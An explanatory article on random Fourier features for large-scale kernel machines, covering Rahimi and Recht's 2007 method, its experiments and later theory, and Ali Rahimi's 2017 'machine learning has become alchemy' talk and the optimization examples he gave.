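# Random Fourier features and Ali Rahimi's "machine learning has become alchemy" talk

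## How random Fourier features replace a kernel

Random Fourier features are a method for training kernel machines, a family of machine learning predictors, on datasets too large for the standard algorithms. Ali Rahimi, then at Intel Research Seattle, and Benjamin Recht, then at Caltech, presented the method in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), a short paper at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The conference gave the paper its Test of Time award in 2017, and Rahimi said in his acceptance talk that machine learning had become alchemy.

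### Kernel machines and the cost of a large dataset

A machine learning program fits a predictor to examples. Each example pairs a data point x, which is a list of d numbers, with a known answer t, such as the type of forest on a plot of land. The predictor's training error is its error on these examples, and its test error is its error on data not used in training. Test error matters more, because a predictor can fit its examples closely and still do badly on new data. A neural network is a predictor that alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, layer after layer. The usual way to train one is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the training error.

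A kernel machine compares data points using a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar x and y are and equals an inner product in some feature space. A map φ turns each point into a list of numbers, its features, and k(x, y) is the sum of the products of the matching features of x and y. For example, when u and v are single numbers, the kernel k(u, v) = (1 + uv)² expands to 1 + 2uv + u²v², which is the inner product of (1, √2·u, u²) and (1, √2·v, v²).

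Here the lists have three entries and the kernel saves little work. Other kernels correspond to infinitely long lists, yet a one-line formula still evaluates them. As Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola explain in *Kernel methods in machine learning* (2008), an algorithm that uses the data only through inner products can therefore work in the feature space without computing any features. Replacing the inner products with a kernel in this way is known as the kernel trick. A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as the distance ‖x − y‖ grows. In practice the user also picks a width, which sets how fast the kernel falls.

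The predictor itself is a weighted sum of kernel values between the new point x and the n training points:

f(x) = c₁k(x₁, x) + c₂k(x₂, x) + … + cₙk(xₙ, x)

Training means finding the weights c. The best-known kernel machine, the support vector machine (SVM), usually sets many of them to zero. The training points with nonzero weights are called support vectors. With enough data, a kernel machine can approximate any function or decision boundary, which is why so many people used the method in 2007.

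Kernel methods scaled poorly to large training sets. Standard training uses the kernel value of every pair of the n training points, an n by n table called the kernel matrix or Gram matrix. One benchmark of the time, Forest Cover, has 522,911 points, so its kernel matrix has about 273 billion entries and takes up roughly two terabytes at eight bytes each. Tsang, Kwok and Cheung (2005), in *Core Vector Machines*, ran most of their tests on desktop machines with 512 megabytes of memory. They wrote that standard SVM training takes time of order n³ and memory of order n². Practical software adjusted a few weights at a time and stopped at a near-optimal answer, and its running time grew more slowly, between n and n^2.3. Even so, Rahimi and Recht wrote that training on half a million examples might take days on the most powerful workstation. Prediction was slow too, since the sum can run over much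 of the training set.

At NIPS 2006, people were speculating about whether deep networks, meaning neural networks with many layers, could compete with kernel SVMs. Deep networks had just become competitive with linear methods on large datasets, but nobody could train a kernel SVM on that much data. Rahimi and Recht developed random features to make the comparison possible.

Earlier shortcuts had mostly worked on the kernel matrix. Some discarded entries or whole rows, and others approximated it with a product of two thinner matrices. Rahimi and Recht proposed factoring the kernel function instead. They wanted an explicit map z that turns each point into a short list of features, such that the inner product z(x)'z(y) is close to k(x, y) for any two points. The map does not depend on the data, and one can train a fast linear method on these features.

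### The method, step by step

The construction applies to shift-invariant kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel, where k(x, y) depends only on the difference x − y. The construction relies on Bochner's theorem, a classical result of harmonic analysis. *Random Fourier Features in Near-Linear Time* (2026) states the theorem for continuous functions of x − y that equal 1 when x = y. Such a function is positive definite exactly when it is the Fourier transform of some probability distribution.

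Positive definite means that for any points and any weights c, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative. Every kernel passes this test, because the sum is the squared length of the vector c₁φ(x₁) + c₂φ(x₂) + …, and a squared length cannot be negative. The Fourier transform splits a function into waves of different frequencies. For a general function some waves may enter with negative weight. Bochner's theorem rules that out for kernels, so the weights can serve as probabilities, and a computer can draw frequencies at random in proportion to them. Written out, with p for the distribution and ω for a frequency (a vector of d numbers, like the data):

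k(x − y) = ∫ p(ω) exp(iω'(x − y)) dω = E[cos(ω'(x − y))]

The complex exponential reduces to a cosine because k and p are both real. E stands for the average over frequencies from p, so the kernel value of two points is the average of a cosine, which one can estimate from a sample of frequencies.

The user picks a kernel, works out its Fourier transform p, and draws D frequencies independently from p. For the Gaussian kernel above, p is the standard normal distribution in d dimensions. The Laplacian kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖₁), where ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences along each axis. Its p is a product of Cauchy distributions, which have much heavier tails than the normal distribution and so yield very high frequencies more often.

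**Mapping the data.** A cosine of the difference x − y is not yet an inner product of something about x with something about y. The school identity cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b separates the two. Each frequency contributes the pair (cos(ω'x), sin(ω'x)), and the whole map is

z(x) = (1/√D) (cos(ω₁'x), sin(ω₁'x), cos(ω₂'x), sin(ω₂'x), …)

with 2D entries in all. The inner product z(x)'z(y) is then the mean of cos(ω'(x − y)) over the D sampled frequencies, and its expected value is exactly k(x, y). In the running text of the 2007 paper the pair appears as (cos(x), sin(x)), with the frequency missing. This is a misprint. The identity that follows it holds only with ω'x inside both functions, and the paper's own algorithm listing has the correct version.

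Geometrically, each frequency projects the data onto a random line and winds that line around a circle. Points that are close together land close together on every circle, while distant points may land close together on one circle by chance, but not on most of them.

**Fitting the weights.** Let Z be the matrix with one row of features per training point. Rahimi and Recht fitted the weights w by ridge regression, which minimizes

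‖Zw − t‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared training error, and the second, scaled by a constant λ that the user sets, keeps the weights small. Solving one linear system with 2D unknowns gives the w that minimizes the sum, and the prediction for a new point x is then w'z(x). With 32,000 training points and D = 500, a 1,000-by-1,000 system replaces a kernel matrix with a billion entries. Doubling the data only doubles the work of setting up the system.

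Prediction also takes less computation, though the saving is smaller than the paper states. The paper puts the number of operations on the order of D + d, but computing D projections of a d-dimensional point takes about D times d multiplications unless the frequencies have special structure. The frequencies also have to stay in memory, since every new point needs the same ones. *Random features for Grassmannian kernel approximation with bounded rank-one projections* (2026) is a recent attempt to reduce that storage for one class of kernels.

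The resulting predictor closely resembles a neural network with one hidden layer of cosines and sines. The weights into that layer are random and fixed, and only the weights out of it are trained. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), which Recht wrote with Moritz Hardt, calls such predictors "randomly wired neural networks" and illustrates the comparison with a sum of Gaussian bumps. In a kernel machine, the bumps are centered on the training points. In a neural network, good centers are found by training, and in a random feature method, they are picked at random. Without the search for centers, training is an easy problem, with no bad local minima for gradient descent to get stuck in. However, according to the same book, random features often need many more dimensions to predict as well as a neural network.

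### A worked example

For the one-dimensional Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), the true value at the points 0 and 1 is exp(−1/2), or about 0.607. The frequencies come from the standard normal distribution, and four draws might give 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and 2.0.

At the point 0 every cosine is 1 and every sine is 0. At the point 1 the features are the cosines and sines of the frequencies themselves. Since D = 4, the factor 1/√D is 1/2:

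z(0) = ½ (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0)

z(1) = ½ (0.955, 0.296, 0.362, −0.932, 0.697, 0.717, −0.416, 0.909)

The sines drop out of the inner product, which leaves ¼ (0.955 + 0.362 + 0.697 − 0.416) = 0.400. This is too low by 0.207, mostly because of the frequency 2.0, which puts the two points almost a third of the way around the circle from each other.

An error of this size is typical for four draws. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (Sutherland and Schneider, 2015) derives the variance of a single cosine, which for this kernel and two points at distance Δ is ½(1 − exp(−Δ²))². At Δ = 1 the variance is 0.200, so the standard error of the estimate is 0.447/√D. That is 0.22 for four frequencies, 0.045 for a hundred, and 0.0045 for ten thousand. Each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many frequencies, as with any estimate by random sampling. The standard error is zero for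 a point compared with itself, because cos² + sin² = 1 at every frequency, and approaches 0.707/√D as the points move apart.

Many users run a different version of the map, √2 cos(ω'x + b), where b is a random shift between 0 and 2π. The 2007 paper mentions in passing that this version also has the right expected value. It needs one entry per frequency instead of a cosine and sine pair, so a vector of a given length can hold twice as many frequencies. But the random shift adds noise, and Sutherland and Schneider showed that for the Gaussian kernel this noise always outweighs the benefit of the extra frequencies. With 200 entries and the points 0 and 1, their formulas give a standard error of 0.059 for the shifted cosines and 0.045 for the cosine and sine pairs. At the time, all three software libraries they knew of used the shifted version, and none of the papers they surveyed mentioned that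 there was a choice.

### Random binning

Rahimi and Recht's paper contains a second map, random binning, which uses grids instead of waves. It places a grid with spacing δ over the number line and shifts it by a random amount. Two points x and y fall into the same bin with probability max(0, 1 − |x − y|/δ), a tent-shaped kernel. If the spacing is also random, the probability of sharing a bin is a mixture of tents, and for some kernels a suitable distribution of δ makes this mixture equal the kernel. For the one-dimensional Laplacian kernel exp(−|x − y|), the density of δ is δ exp(−δ), and the points 0 and 1 share a bin 37% of the time. In d dimensions each axis gets its own grid, and the probabilities multiply. The feature vector for one grid has a 1 for the bin that holds the point and 0 for all others, and the average inner product over P such grids estimates the kernel. This method does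 not work for the Gaussian kernel because its second derivative is negative near zero, so the formula for the distribution of δ would give negative probabilities. *The Mondrian Kernel* (2016) found that binning approached the Laplacian kernel faster per nonzero feature, but that Fourier features would do better if all features were counted, since almost all entries of a binning vector are zero. *Revisiting Random Binning Features* (2018) reports that binning converges orders of magnitude faster in practice, and that the standard sampling analysis does not explain why.

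### The experiments of 2007

Rahimi and Recht tested both maps, each with ridge regression, on five standard datasets. They compared them with exact SVM software and with the Core Vector Machine of Tsang and colleagues, then among the fastest ways to train a kernel machine. The Core Vector Machine recasts SVM training as a search for the smallest ball around the data in feature space, which a small subset of the points can determine. The table gives test error and computing time. Error is the root-mean-square error relative to the size of the true values for the two regression tasks, and the share of test points misclassified for the others.

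| Dataset | Training points | Fourier features | Random binning | Core Vector Machine | Exact SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU (regression) | 6,500 | 3.6%, 20 s (D = 300) | 5.3%, 3 min | 5.5%, 51 s | 11%, 31 s |
| Census (regression) | 18,000 | 5%, 36 s (D = 500) | 7.5%, 19 min | 8.8%, 7.5 min | 9%, 13 min |
| Adult | 32,000 | 14.9%, 9 s (D = 500) | 15.3%, 1.5 min | 14.8%, 73 min | 15.1%, 7 min |
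| Forest Cover | 522,000 | 11.6%, 71 min (D = 5,000) | 2.2%, 25 min | 2.3%, 7.5 h | 2.2%, 44 h |
| KDDCUP99 | 4,900,000 | 7.3%, 1.5 min (D = 50) | 7.3%, 35 min | 6.2%, 1.4 s | 8.3%, under 1 s (small sample) |

Fourier features had their clearest success on the Adult dataset. All four methods made about the same number of mistakes, but Fourier features took 9 seconds, compared with 7 minutes for the exact SVM.

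The two regression results look even better, but they deserve more suspicion. On the CPU dataset, the approximation had a third of the exact kernel machine's error, and there is no obvious reason it should do so much better than the method it approximates. *The Mondrian Kernel* later reported 3.1% error on the same dataset from an exact computation with the Laplacian kernel. The exact machine's 11% was therefore probably a weak baseline, because of its kernel or settings, and the result suggests that 300 random frequencies came close to what a well-chosen exact kernel can do.

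KDDCUP99, a dataset of network connections in which the task is to detect attacks, is a weak test despite its size. Rahimi and Recht explained in a footnote that they included it for completeness, and that an SVM trained on 50 random examples out of almost five million gets about 8% error. The Core Vector Machine had the lowest error, 6.2%, but this rose to 18% when they shuffled the training data and to 49% when they changed one parameter by 15%.

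On Forest Cover, Fourier features had 11.6% error, more than five times the exact SVM's 2.2%, even with ten times as many frequencies as on Adult. Random binning matched the SVM's error and took 25 minutes instead of 44 hours.

Rahimi and Recht attributed the difference to the kind of task. They wrote that Fourier features do better where prediction is largely interpolation, filling in a smooth function between known points. Binning does better on what they called memorization tasks, for which an SVM needs many support vectors, because binning preserves information about which points are neighbors. Forest Cover is one such task. Tsang and colleagues had found that an SVM needed more than ten thousand support vectors on it, and that a good low-rank approximation of the kernel matrix would take thousands of basis vectors. With binning, each doubling of the training set cut the test error by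 up to 40%.

The mathematics makes the explanation plausible. Under a Gaussian kernel the random frequencies are mostly low, and a sum of slow waves cannot easily follow a boundary that twists around small groups of points. Each wave also runs through the whole space, so changing its weight to fix one region disturbs all the others, while a bin's weight affects only the points inside it. Binning also had more weights. It used just 50 grids on Forest Cover, but every occupied bin in every grid has its own weight, and one grid can have as many occupied bins as there are training points.

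Still, no experiment in the paper isolates the cause. Rahimi and Recht did not say which kernel the Fourier features approximated. Binning cannot approximate the Gaussian kernel, so the two columns may differ in their kernels as well as their maps. Rahimi and Recht noted that both kinds of features could be combined in one vector, but gave no results for this.

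## Why a few hundred random features are enough

In the 2017 talk, Rahimi admitted that the original paper had left a puzzle. Its theory required tens of thousands of random features to approximate a kernel to within 1%, yet a few hundred had predicted well, sometimes better than the SVM they were supposed to approximate. The explanation starts from the fact that good predictions do not require a close approximation of the kernel. It came in two stages, in 2008 and about ten years later.

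### The 2007 bound

Rahimi and Recht judged the approximation by its uniform error, the largest gap between z(x)'z(y) and k(x, y) over all pairs of points in a region. They proved that the probability of a uniform error of ε or more is at most

256 (σₚ · diam / ε)² exp(−Dε² / (4(d + 2)))

Here diam is the diameter of the region and σₚ² is the average squared length of a random frequency, so σₚ is larger for kernels that fall off quickly. Setting the bound equal to an acceptable probability of failure and solving for D gives a sufficient number of frequencies.

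The CPU dataset from the 2007 experiments has d = 21. Suppose that σₚ times the diameter is 10, which for the standard Gaussian kernel means a region only about 2.2 units across. For a 1% error and a 1% chance of failure,

D = (4 · 23 / 0.01²) · ln(256 · 1000² / 0.01) = 920,000 · 23.97 ≈ 22 million

The experiment used 300 frequencies, which is too few for the bound to be informative. Even for an error of 1, as large as the kernel's highest value, the formula gives an upper bound of about 980 on a probability, which can never exceed 1.

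The figure of tens of thousands comes from the factor 1/ε² alone, which is 10,000 for a 1% error, and leaves out the constants and the dimension. It is about right for a single pair of points. When the points are far apart, the standard error is 0.707/√D, so an error below 1% with 99% confidence takes about 33,000 frequencies. The rest of the 22 million comes from requiring the bound to hold for all pairs at once. The proof covers the region with small balls, bounds the error at the center of each, and limits how much the error can change between centers. The number of balls grows exponentially with d, which is why d + 2 appears in the bound.

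Part of the gap exists because the proof gives a loose bound. Sutherland and Schneider reduced the constant from 256 to 66, but it sits inside a logarithm, so the change hardly matters. Their sharpest bound, which uses the variance of the cosines, lowers the number of frequencies needed in the example to about 10 million for the Gaussian kernel. All of these bounds were still loose in their one-dimensional simulations, but the average uniform error did fall almost exactly as 1/√D, as the bounds predicted. No better proof could show that 300 frequencies approximate the kernel to within 1%, because the standard error is about 0.04 for distant points, where the Gaussian kernel is close to zero.

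Sutherland and Schneider also bounded how much an error in the kernel can change predictions. If the approximate kernel is never off by more than ε, the predictions of ridge regression with the exact and the approximate kernel differ by at most ε(λ₀ + 1)/λ₀² times the typical size of the answers, where λ₀ is the penalty λ divided by the number of training points. With λ₀ = 0.01 and a 1% error in the kernel, the bound allows the predictions to differ by 101 times the typical size of the answers. A guarantee based on the kernel error is therefore of little use here, even when the approximation is good.

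### Random kitchen sinks

Rahimi and Recht's *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008) analyzes random features without reference to a kernel. The user picks any bounded feature function φ(x; w) and a probability distribution p for its parameters w, draws K sets of parameters from p, and fits only the weights on the K resulting features. The features can be cosines, step functions, or the S-shaped curves of older neural networks. The analysis compares this predictor's test error with the lowest error that any function in a certain class could reach.

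The class contains the functions

f(x) = ∫ α(w) φ(x; w) dw, with |α(w)| ≤ C p(w)

These functions are mixtures of all possible features, in which no feature has a weight greater than C times its probability density under p. A feature that p rarely produces can therefore have only a small weight. If the features are cosines, the class consists of functions whose Fourier transform stays below C times p.

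With n training points, the theorem bounds the excess error, meaning the expected loss of the fitted predictor minus the lowest expected loss in the class. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it is at most of order

(1/√n + 1/√K) · LC √(log(1/δ))

where L is the steepest slope of the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. The proof has two steps, one for each term in the first bracket.

**Approximation.** Let f* be the best function in the class, with weights α*(w). If the random draw produces w₁, …, w_K, the k-th feature gets the weight α*(w_k) / (K p(w_k)). Dividing by p corrects for some features being more likely to be drawn than others, so the weighted sum equals f* on average. The sum is a mean of K independent random functions, so it approaches f* at the rate 1/√K, like any sample mean approaching its expected value. None of its weights exceeds C/K. Nobody can compute these weights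 in practice, since f* is unknown, but the proof only requires that they exist.

**Estimation.** The program picks the weights that do best on the training data, and these may do worse on new data. A standard result from learning theory bounds this gap simultaneously for all functions with weights of at most C/K. The bound is of order 1/√n and does not grow with K, because the cap on each weight falls as K rises. The fitted predictor is therefore almost as good on new data as the best one available with these K features, which by the first step is almost as good as f*.

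Features that approximated the kernel uniformly well would work for every function one might want to learn, but the 2008 theorem requires them to work for only one, the best predictor for the task. A random sample of features can do that even while its inner products are still poor estimates of the kernel.

The theorem's constants are still too large to account for a few hundred features. At δ = 0.01 the approximation term is about 4LC/√K, so 400 features allow an excess error of 0.2 LC. When L = 1, that is a fifth of the largest prediction the class permits. The theorem is more informative about scaling. Once K is about as large as n, the 1/√n term dominates and adding features helps little. For the CPU dataset this suggests about 6,500 features. That is far fewer than 22 million but about ten times the 600 that the experiment used (a cosine and a sine for each frequency).

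Rahimi and Recht tested the recipe against AdaBoost, a popular method that adds simple predictors one at a time, choosing each to correct the mistakes of the previous ones. Both methods used decision stumps, which check whether one coordinate of a data point is above a threshold. AdaBoost searched for good stumps, while the random version picked the coordinate and threshold at random. They ran both on Adult, a sample of 50,000 points from KDDCUP99, and a dataset for recognizing human activities. The random version came close to AdaBoost's accuracy. It needed more stumps to reach a given error but took between a tenth and a thousandth of the time, counting both training and prediction.

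About 200 of the 223 coordinates in the activity data are irrelevant to the task. If the random version picks coordinates uniformly, about nine in ten of its stumps are useless. It made up for this with the large number of stumps it could use.

### From n features to √n

Rudi and Rosasco (2018) proved in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* that random features can save computing time in ridge regression without giving up accuracy. On the order of √n log n features are enough for an excess error of order 1/√n, the same guarantee as for exact kernel ridge regression. In the worst case, no method can improve on that rate. If K had to be of order n to match an exact kernel machine, random features would save less than the 2007 experiments suggest.

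For n = 1,000,000, √n is 1,000 and log n is 13.8, so the number of features needed falls from about a million to about 14,000, up to a constant factor. An exact kernel matrix for this many points has a trillion entries and takes up eight terabytes. The linear system for 14,000 features takes up about 1.5 gigabytes.

The square root comes from the penalty in ridge regression. With a penalty of λ₀ per training point, ridge regression keeps a fraction μ/(μ + λ₀) of the fit along a direction in the kernel's feature space where the data have variance μ. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the variances add up to at most 1. Each fraction is smaller than μ/λ₀, so the fractions add up to at most 1/λ₀, which is √n because Rudi and Rosasco set λ₀ = 1/√n. Even exact kernel ridge regression therefore uses the equivalent of at most √n directions, although its feature space may have infinitely many. Random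 features have to approximate these directions well, but errors in the others have little effect on the fit. The logarithmic factor accounts for the extra draws needed to make it unlikely that the sample misses an important direction.

This result makes the numbers from 2007 much less surprising. Ignoring the constant, √n log n is about 710 for the CPU dataset, where the experiment used 600 features, and about 1,900 for Adult, where it used 1,000. For Forest Cover it is about 9,500, and the experiment used 10,000, but the error was still five times that of the exact SVM. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that random features meet the same worst-case bound as the exact method. On an easier problem the exact method can learn faster than the bound, and Rudi and Rosasco showed that more random features may then be needed to match it. Drawing the features from a distribution suited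 to the problem can reduce the number again, sometimes to far below √n, but this requires some knowledge of the data.

These results only limit how much worse the approximation can be, so they don't explain why random features sometimes did better than the SVM. A more likely reason is the weak exact baseline on the CPU dataset.

Later work has mostly extended the √n result to other settings. Nguyen and Mücke (2025), in *Random feature approximation for general spectral methods*, proved it for gradient descent and for faster variants that use momentum. They also credit Lanthaler and Nelsen with removing the logarithm for ridge regression in 2023. *Random Features for Operator-Valued Kernels* (2026) tests the theory directly with a kernel that describes very wide neural networks. For d-dimensional data, the theory requires on the order of √n · (d + 2) features. With 5,000 training points, this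 is about 200 for one-dimensional data and 1,100 for a physics dataset with 14 dimensions, again leaving out the constant. In both cases, beyond a threshold of this order, adding features did not lower the test error at a fixed number of training steps.

Most of the theory assumes that the function to be learned belongs to the kernel's function space and that extreme errors in the training answers are rare. Wang's *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and still obtains the best possible rates, under a technical condition on the kernel. The number of features stays the same up to logarithmic factors, but the heavier noise raises the number of training points needed before the guarantee holds. All these guarantees require a well-chosen penalty, and *Adaptive Regularization for Random Features* (2026) develops an early-stopping rule for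 choosing it.

### What fixed features cannot learn

Random features cannot adapt to the data as a trained network's features can, and for some functions this severely limits them. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, studied one of the simplest targets, a single artificial neuron of the kind most networks use. The neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs came from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions.

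They proved that random features cannot efficiently approximate some such neurons, even ones with weights of moderate size. To get the mean squared error down to 1/50, the number of features times the largest weight on any feature must grow exponentially with d. Gradient-based training learns these neurons easily. Each neuron responds to only one direction in the input space, and training can turn a hidden unit towards that direction, whereas in high dimensions almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to it.

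This is compatible with the 2008 theorem because of the constant C. If the neuron belonged to the theorem's class, the approximation step would produce K features with weights of at most C/K, so the number of features times the largest weight would be at most C. C must therefore be exponential in d, which makes the bound useless for this target even though it looks independent of the dimension.

Yehudai and Shamir were responding to several proofs that gradient descent succeeds on very wide networks. In these proofs, the network is so wide that its hidden weights hardly move from their random starting values, so it behaves like a random feature method. If random features cannot learn one neuron, the proofs cannot fully explain why neural networks work. Their approach does work for some useful functions, and Yehudai and Shamir used it to show that wide networks can learn low-degree polynomials,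 though the width required by their proof grows exponentially with the degree.

### Precursors and later uses

The idea of leaving a layer random dates back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron in the 1950s, which had a bottom layer of randomly connected "associator units". *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* opens its introduction with these units, and Yann LeCun alluded to them in 2017 when he mocked "1957-style" random features. A closer precursor is the random vector functional-link net, which Yoh-Han Pao, Gwang-Hoon Park and Dejan Sobajic described in 1994. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his annotated bibliography *Random Feature Methods in Machine Learning* (2021), calls it "a highly similar idea, if not in fact formally identical". Rahimi and Recht added the link to kernels and the guarantees on test error.

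Shalizi's list also includes Fastfood, a 2013 method for computing the features faster. It replaces the table of independent random numbers with a product of structured matrices, which reduces the number of operations from about D times d to about D times log d and saves most of the memory.

Theorists use random features as a simplified neural network. *Weighted Sums* and its successors analyze how many features a practical method needs. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) covers the equivalent problem of how wide a network must be to predict as well as its infinitely wide limit.

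Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, applied random Fourier features to programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program benefits from a bonus for trying unfamiliar situations. Counting visits does not work in a continuous space, where the program may never encounter exactly the same situation twice. Kernel methods can estimate how much the program would learn from a new situation, but the amount of computation grows as the cube of the number of past observations. With random features, the amount of computation depends on the number of features instead. The method did about as well as established exploration methods based on neural networks.

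For this purpose, how closely the features approximate the kernel matters again, because the kernel supplies the estimate of what is still unknown. Radji and Maillard base their guarantee on the 2007 uniform bound, which they state for features with random shifts. Sutherland and Schneider had already pointed out that this bound holds only for cosine and sine pairs. Their own bound for the shifted version requires about four times as many entries.

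## What Rahimi said in 2017 and how his examples hold up

Rahimi opened the talk, which he had written with Recht, by describing the mismatch between their 2007 theory and their results. He said that NIPS papers often contained results that the stated theory did not explain, but that the "rigor police" made this hard to get away with in those years. He meant researchers such as Nati Srebro and Manfred Warmuth, who questioned authors closely at their posters. With that scrutiny in mind, he and Recht kept working on the mismatch until they could explain their method without referring to kernels.

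Rahimi said that by 2017 the field had improved in some ways. Researchers shared their code and compared methods on common benchmarks, so others could reproduce their results, and companies worth billions of dollars depended on machine learning. But he said researchers had lost the habit of explaining their own puzzling results. People liked to say that machine learning was the new electricity, and Rahimi suggested that it had instead become alchemy. His criticism covered machine learning as a whole, not only deep learning, although his technical examples all came from training neural networks.

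Rahimi's comparison was partly a compliment. He said alchemy worked, because alchemists developed techniques in metallurgy, medicine, textile dyeing and glassmaking. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists had to abandon most of their theories before modern physics and chemistry could emerge in the 1700s. Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service. But machine learning had begun to affect health care and civic debate, and he wanted systems in those areas to rest on verifiable knowledge.

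Rahimi asked researchers to run more experiments that explain a puzzling result and fewer that only try to beat a benchmark. He said people need simple experiments and simple theorems to understand complicated systems. He also asked for better tools for solving very large systems of linear equations. Nearly all large-scale training relied on variants of gradient descent, and he thought better solvers would let people explore other models and other ways to train them.

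Rahimi gave three technical examples of problems caused by the lack of understanding. He and Recht corrected some of the details a few days later in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017).

### Gradient descent on a two-layer linear network

The first example was a network that multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function between them. The correct answers came from a fixed matrix A without noise, so the right weights would bring the loss to zero. Gradient descent lowered the loss by a few orders of magnitude and then almost stopped. Levenberg-Marquardt, a method for least-squares problems, did not stall. In their notebook for the example, *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum*, Rahimi and Recht also minimized the expected loss directly and got similar curves, so they ruled out a shortage of data as the cause.

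The cause lies in the matrix A. Any matrix splits into separate modes. Each mode takes one direction of the input, multiplies it by a size s, and sends it to one direction of the output. The condition number is the largest s divided by the smallest. In the talk's example it was 10²⁰, so some modes were extremely weak.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already worked out how gradient descent learns such modes. They assumed that the inputs are spread evenly over all directions and that the modes start out separate. The two layers then contribute factors a and b to each mode, and the network has learned the mode when ab = s. The mode adds ½(s − ab)² to the loss, so gradient descent with small steps follows

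da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

If the factors are balanced (a = b), the product p = ab obeys

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

and the time to get from p₀ to p₁ is

t = (1/2s) · ln[p₁(s − p₀) / (p₀(s − p₁))]

A mode therefore takes time 4.6/s to grow from 1% to 99% of s. Each step of gradient descent advances t by the learning rate, which must stay below 1 for training to be stable if the largest mode has size 1. The largest mode then takes at least five steps, and a mode of size 10⁻⁵ takes at least 460,000. Until it is learned, the smaller mode adds at most s²/2, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹, to the loss.

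With ordinary random weights, p may start far above such a small s. It then shrinks roughly as 1/(2t), and the mode's share of the loss shrinks as 1/(8t²). This share is about 10⁻⁷ at t = 1,000 and about 10⁻⁹ at t = 10,000, which looks like a stall on a plot. However, Saxe and colleagues point out that networks of this kind have saddle points but no local minima other than the global ones, so gradient descent is not trapped.

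Levenberg-Marquardt avoids the slowdown by treating the product as linear for small changes in a and b and solving for the changes that would make it equal s. If the factors are balanced and the damping term that limits its steps is left out, each step replaces a with (a + s/a)/2, an ancient rule for computing square roots. Starting from p = 10⁻⁴ with s = 10⁻⁵, four steps bring p to within about 0.01% of s, while gradient descent needs more than 110,000 steps to come within 10%.

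A colleague told Rahimi and Recht that a condition number of 10²⁰ seemed high. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a mode that much weaker than the largest one is lost to rounding. They reran the example with a condition number of 10⁵ and reported similar behavior, which answers the objection about precision. But the weak modes still hardly matter for the loss, because the time to learn a mode of strength s grows as 1/s, while the loss from ignoring it is only s²/2. The example proves that gradient descent is slow on badly conditioned problems, even very simple ones, but it doesn't show that the resulting network predicts badly. That would require the weak modes to matter more in use than in training, for instance because new data lay mostly along the neglected directions.

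It is also unclear how far the example applies to the networks people use. Rahimi and Recht wrote in the addendum that practitioners adjust their networks until gradient descent or a variant can train them. The networks in use are therefore ones that gradient descent handles well, and a faster optimizer can even give them a higher test error. They considered this a defect because it prevents people from designing the model and the optimizer separately.

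Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested the Gauss-Newton method, a close relative of Levenberg-Marquardt, on language models with up to 150 million weights. The full method needs a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large to store. They avoided the table by linearizing the network at each step and using an ordinary optimizer to solve the simplified problem approximately. With batches so large that more data per step no longer helped, Gauss-Newton reached a target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP, one of the best practical optimizers.

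The gain depended on these enormous batches. With a fixed amount of training data, Gauss-Newton did no better than SOAP with batches of up to 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the implementation ran about 1.5 times slower than standard training. So the advantage in the linear example carries over to realistic networks, but mainly by reducing the number of steps.

Rahimi's wish for better solvers has come partly true. The related optimizers SOAP, Shampoo and Muon approximate the curvature within each layer with little computation. Abreu and colleagues cite results in which Shampoo and Muon clearly beat Adam, the most common variant of gradient descent, or its close relative AdamW. A version of Gauss-Newton that treated each layer separately needed 78 steps, so most of the possible gain does not require information about how the layers interact.

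### The rounding failure and other instabilities

Rahimi then read out an email from a colleague. Another team had changed some internal parts of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, to round numbers to the nearest value instead of cutting off the extra digits. The colleague's error rate rose from under 25% to 99.97%. Rahimi blamed fragile optimization methods applied to loss functions that nobody understood.

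The real cause was simpler. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average. At every step, it multiplies the old average by 0.999 and adds (1 − 0.999) times the new squared gradient. According to the addendum, the new rounding turned 0.999 into 1. The average then stays at its starting value of zero, and Adam divides by zero. The addendum does not name the number format, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, would produce this failure. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.996, so cutting off the extra digits turns 0.999 into about 0.996, while rounding to the nearest value turns it into 1.

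Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was a software bug and not a flaw in the algorithm. They stood by two other reports, from TensorFlow's public list of issues, in which adding numbers in a different order led gradient descent to a very different solution. On a computer, the order of addition can change the result. In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

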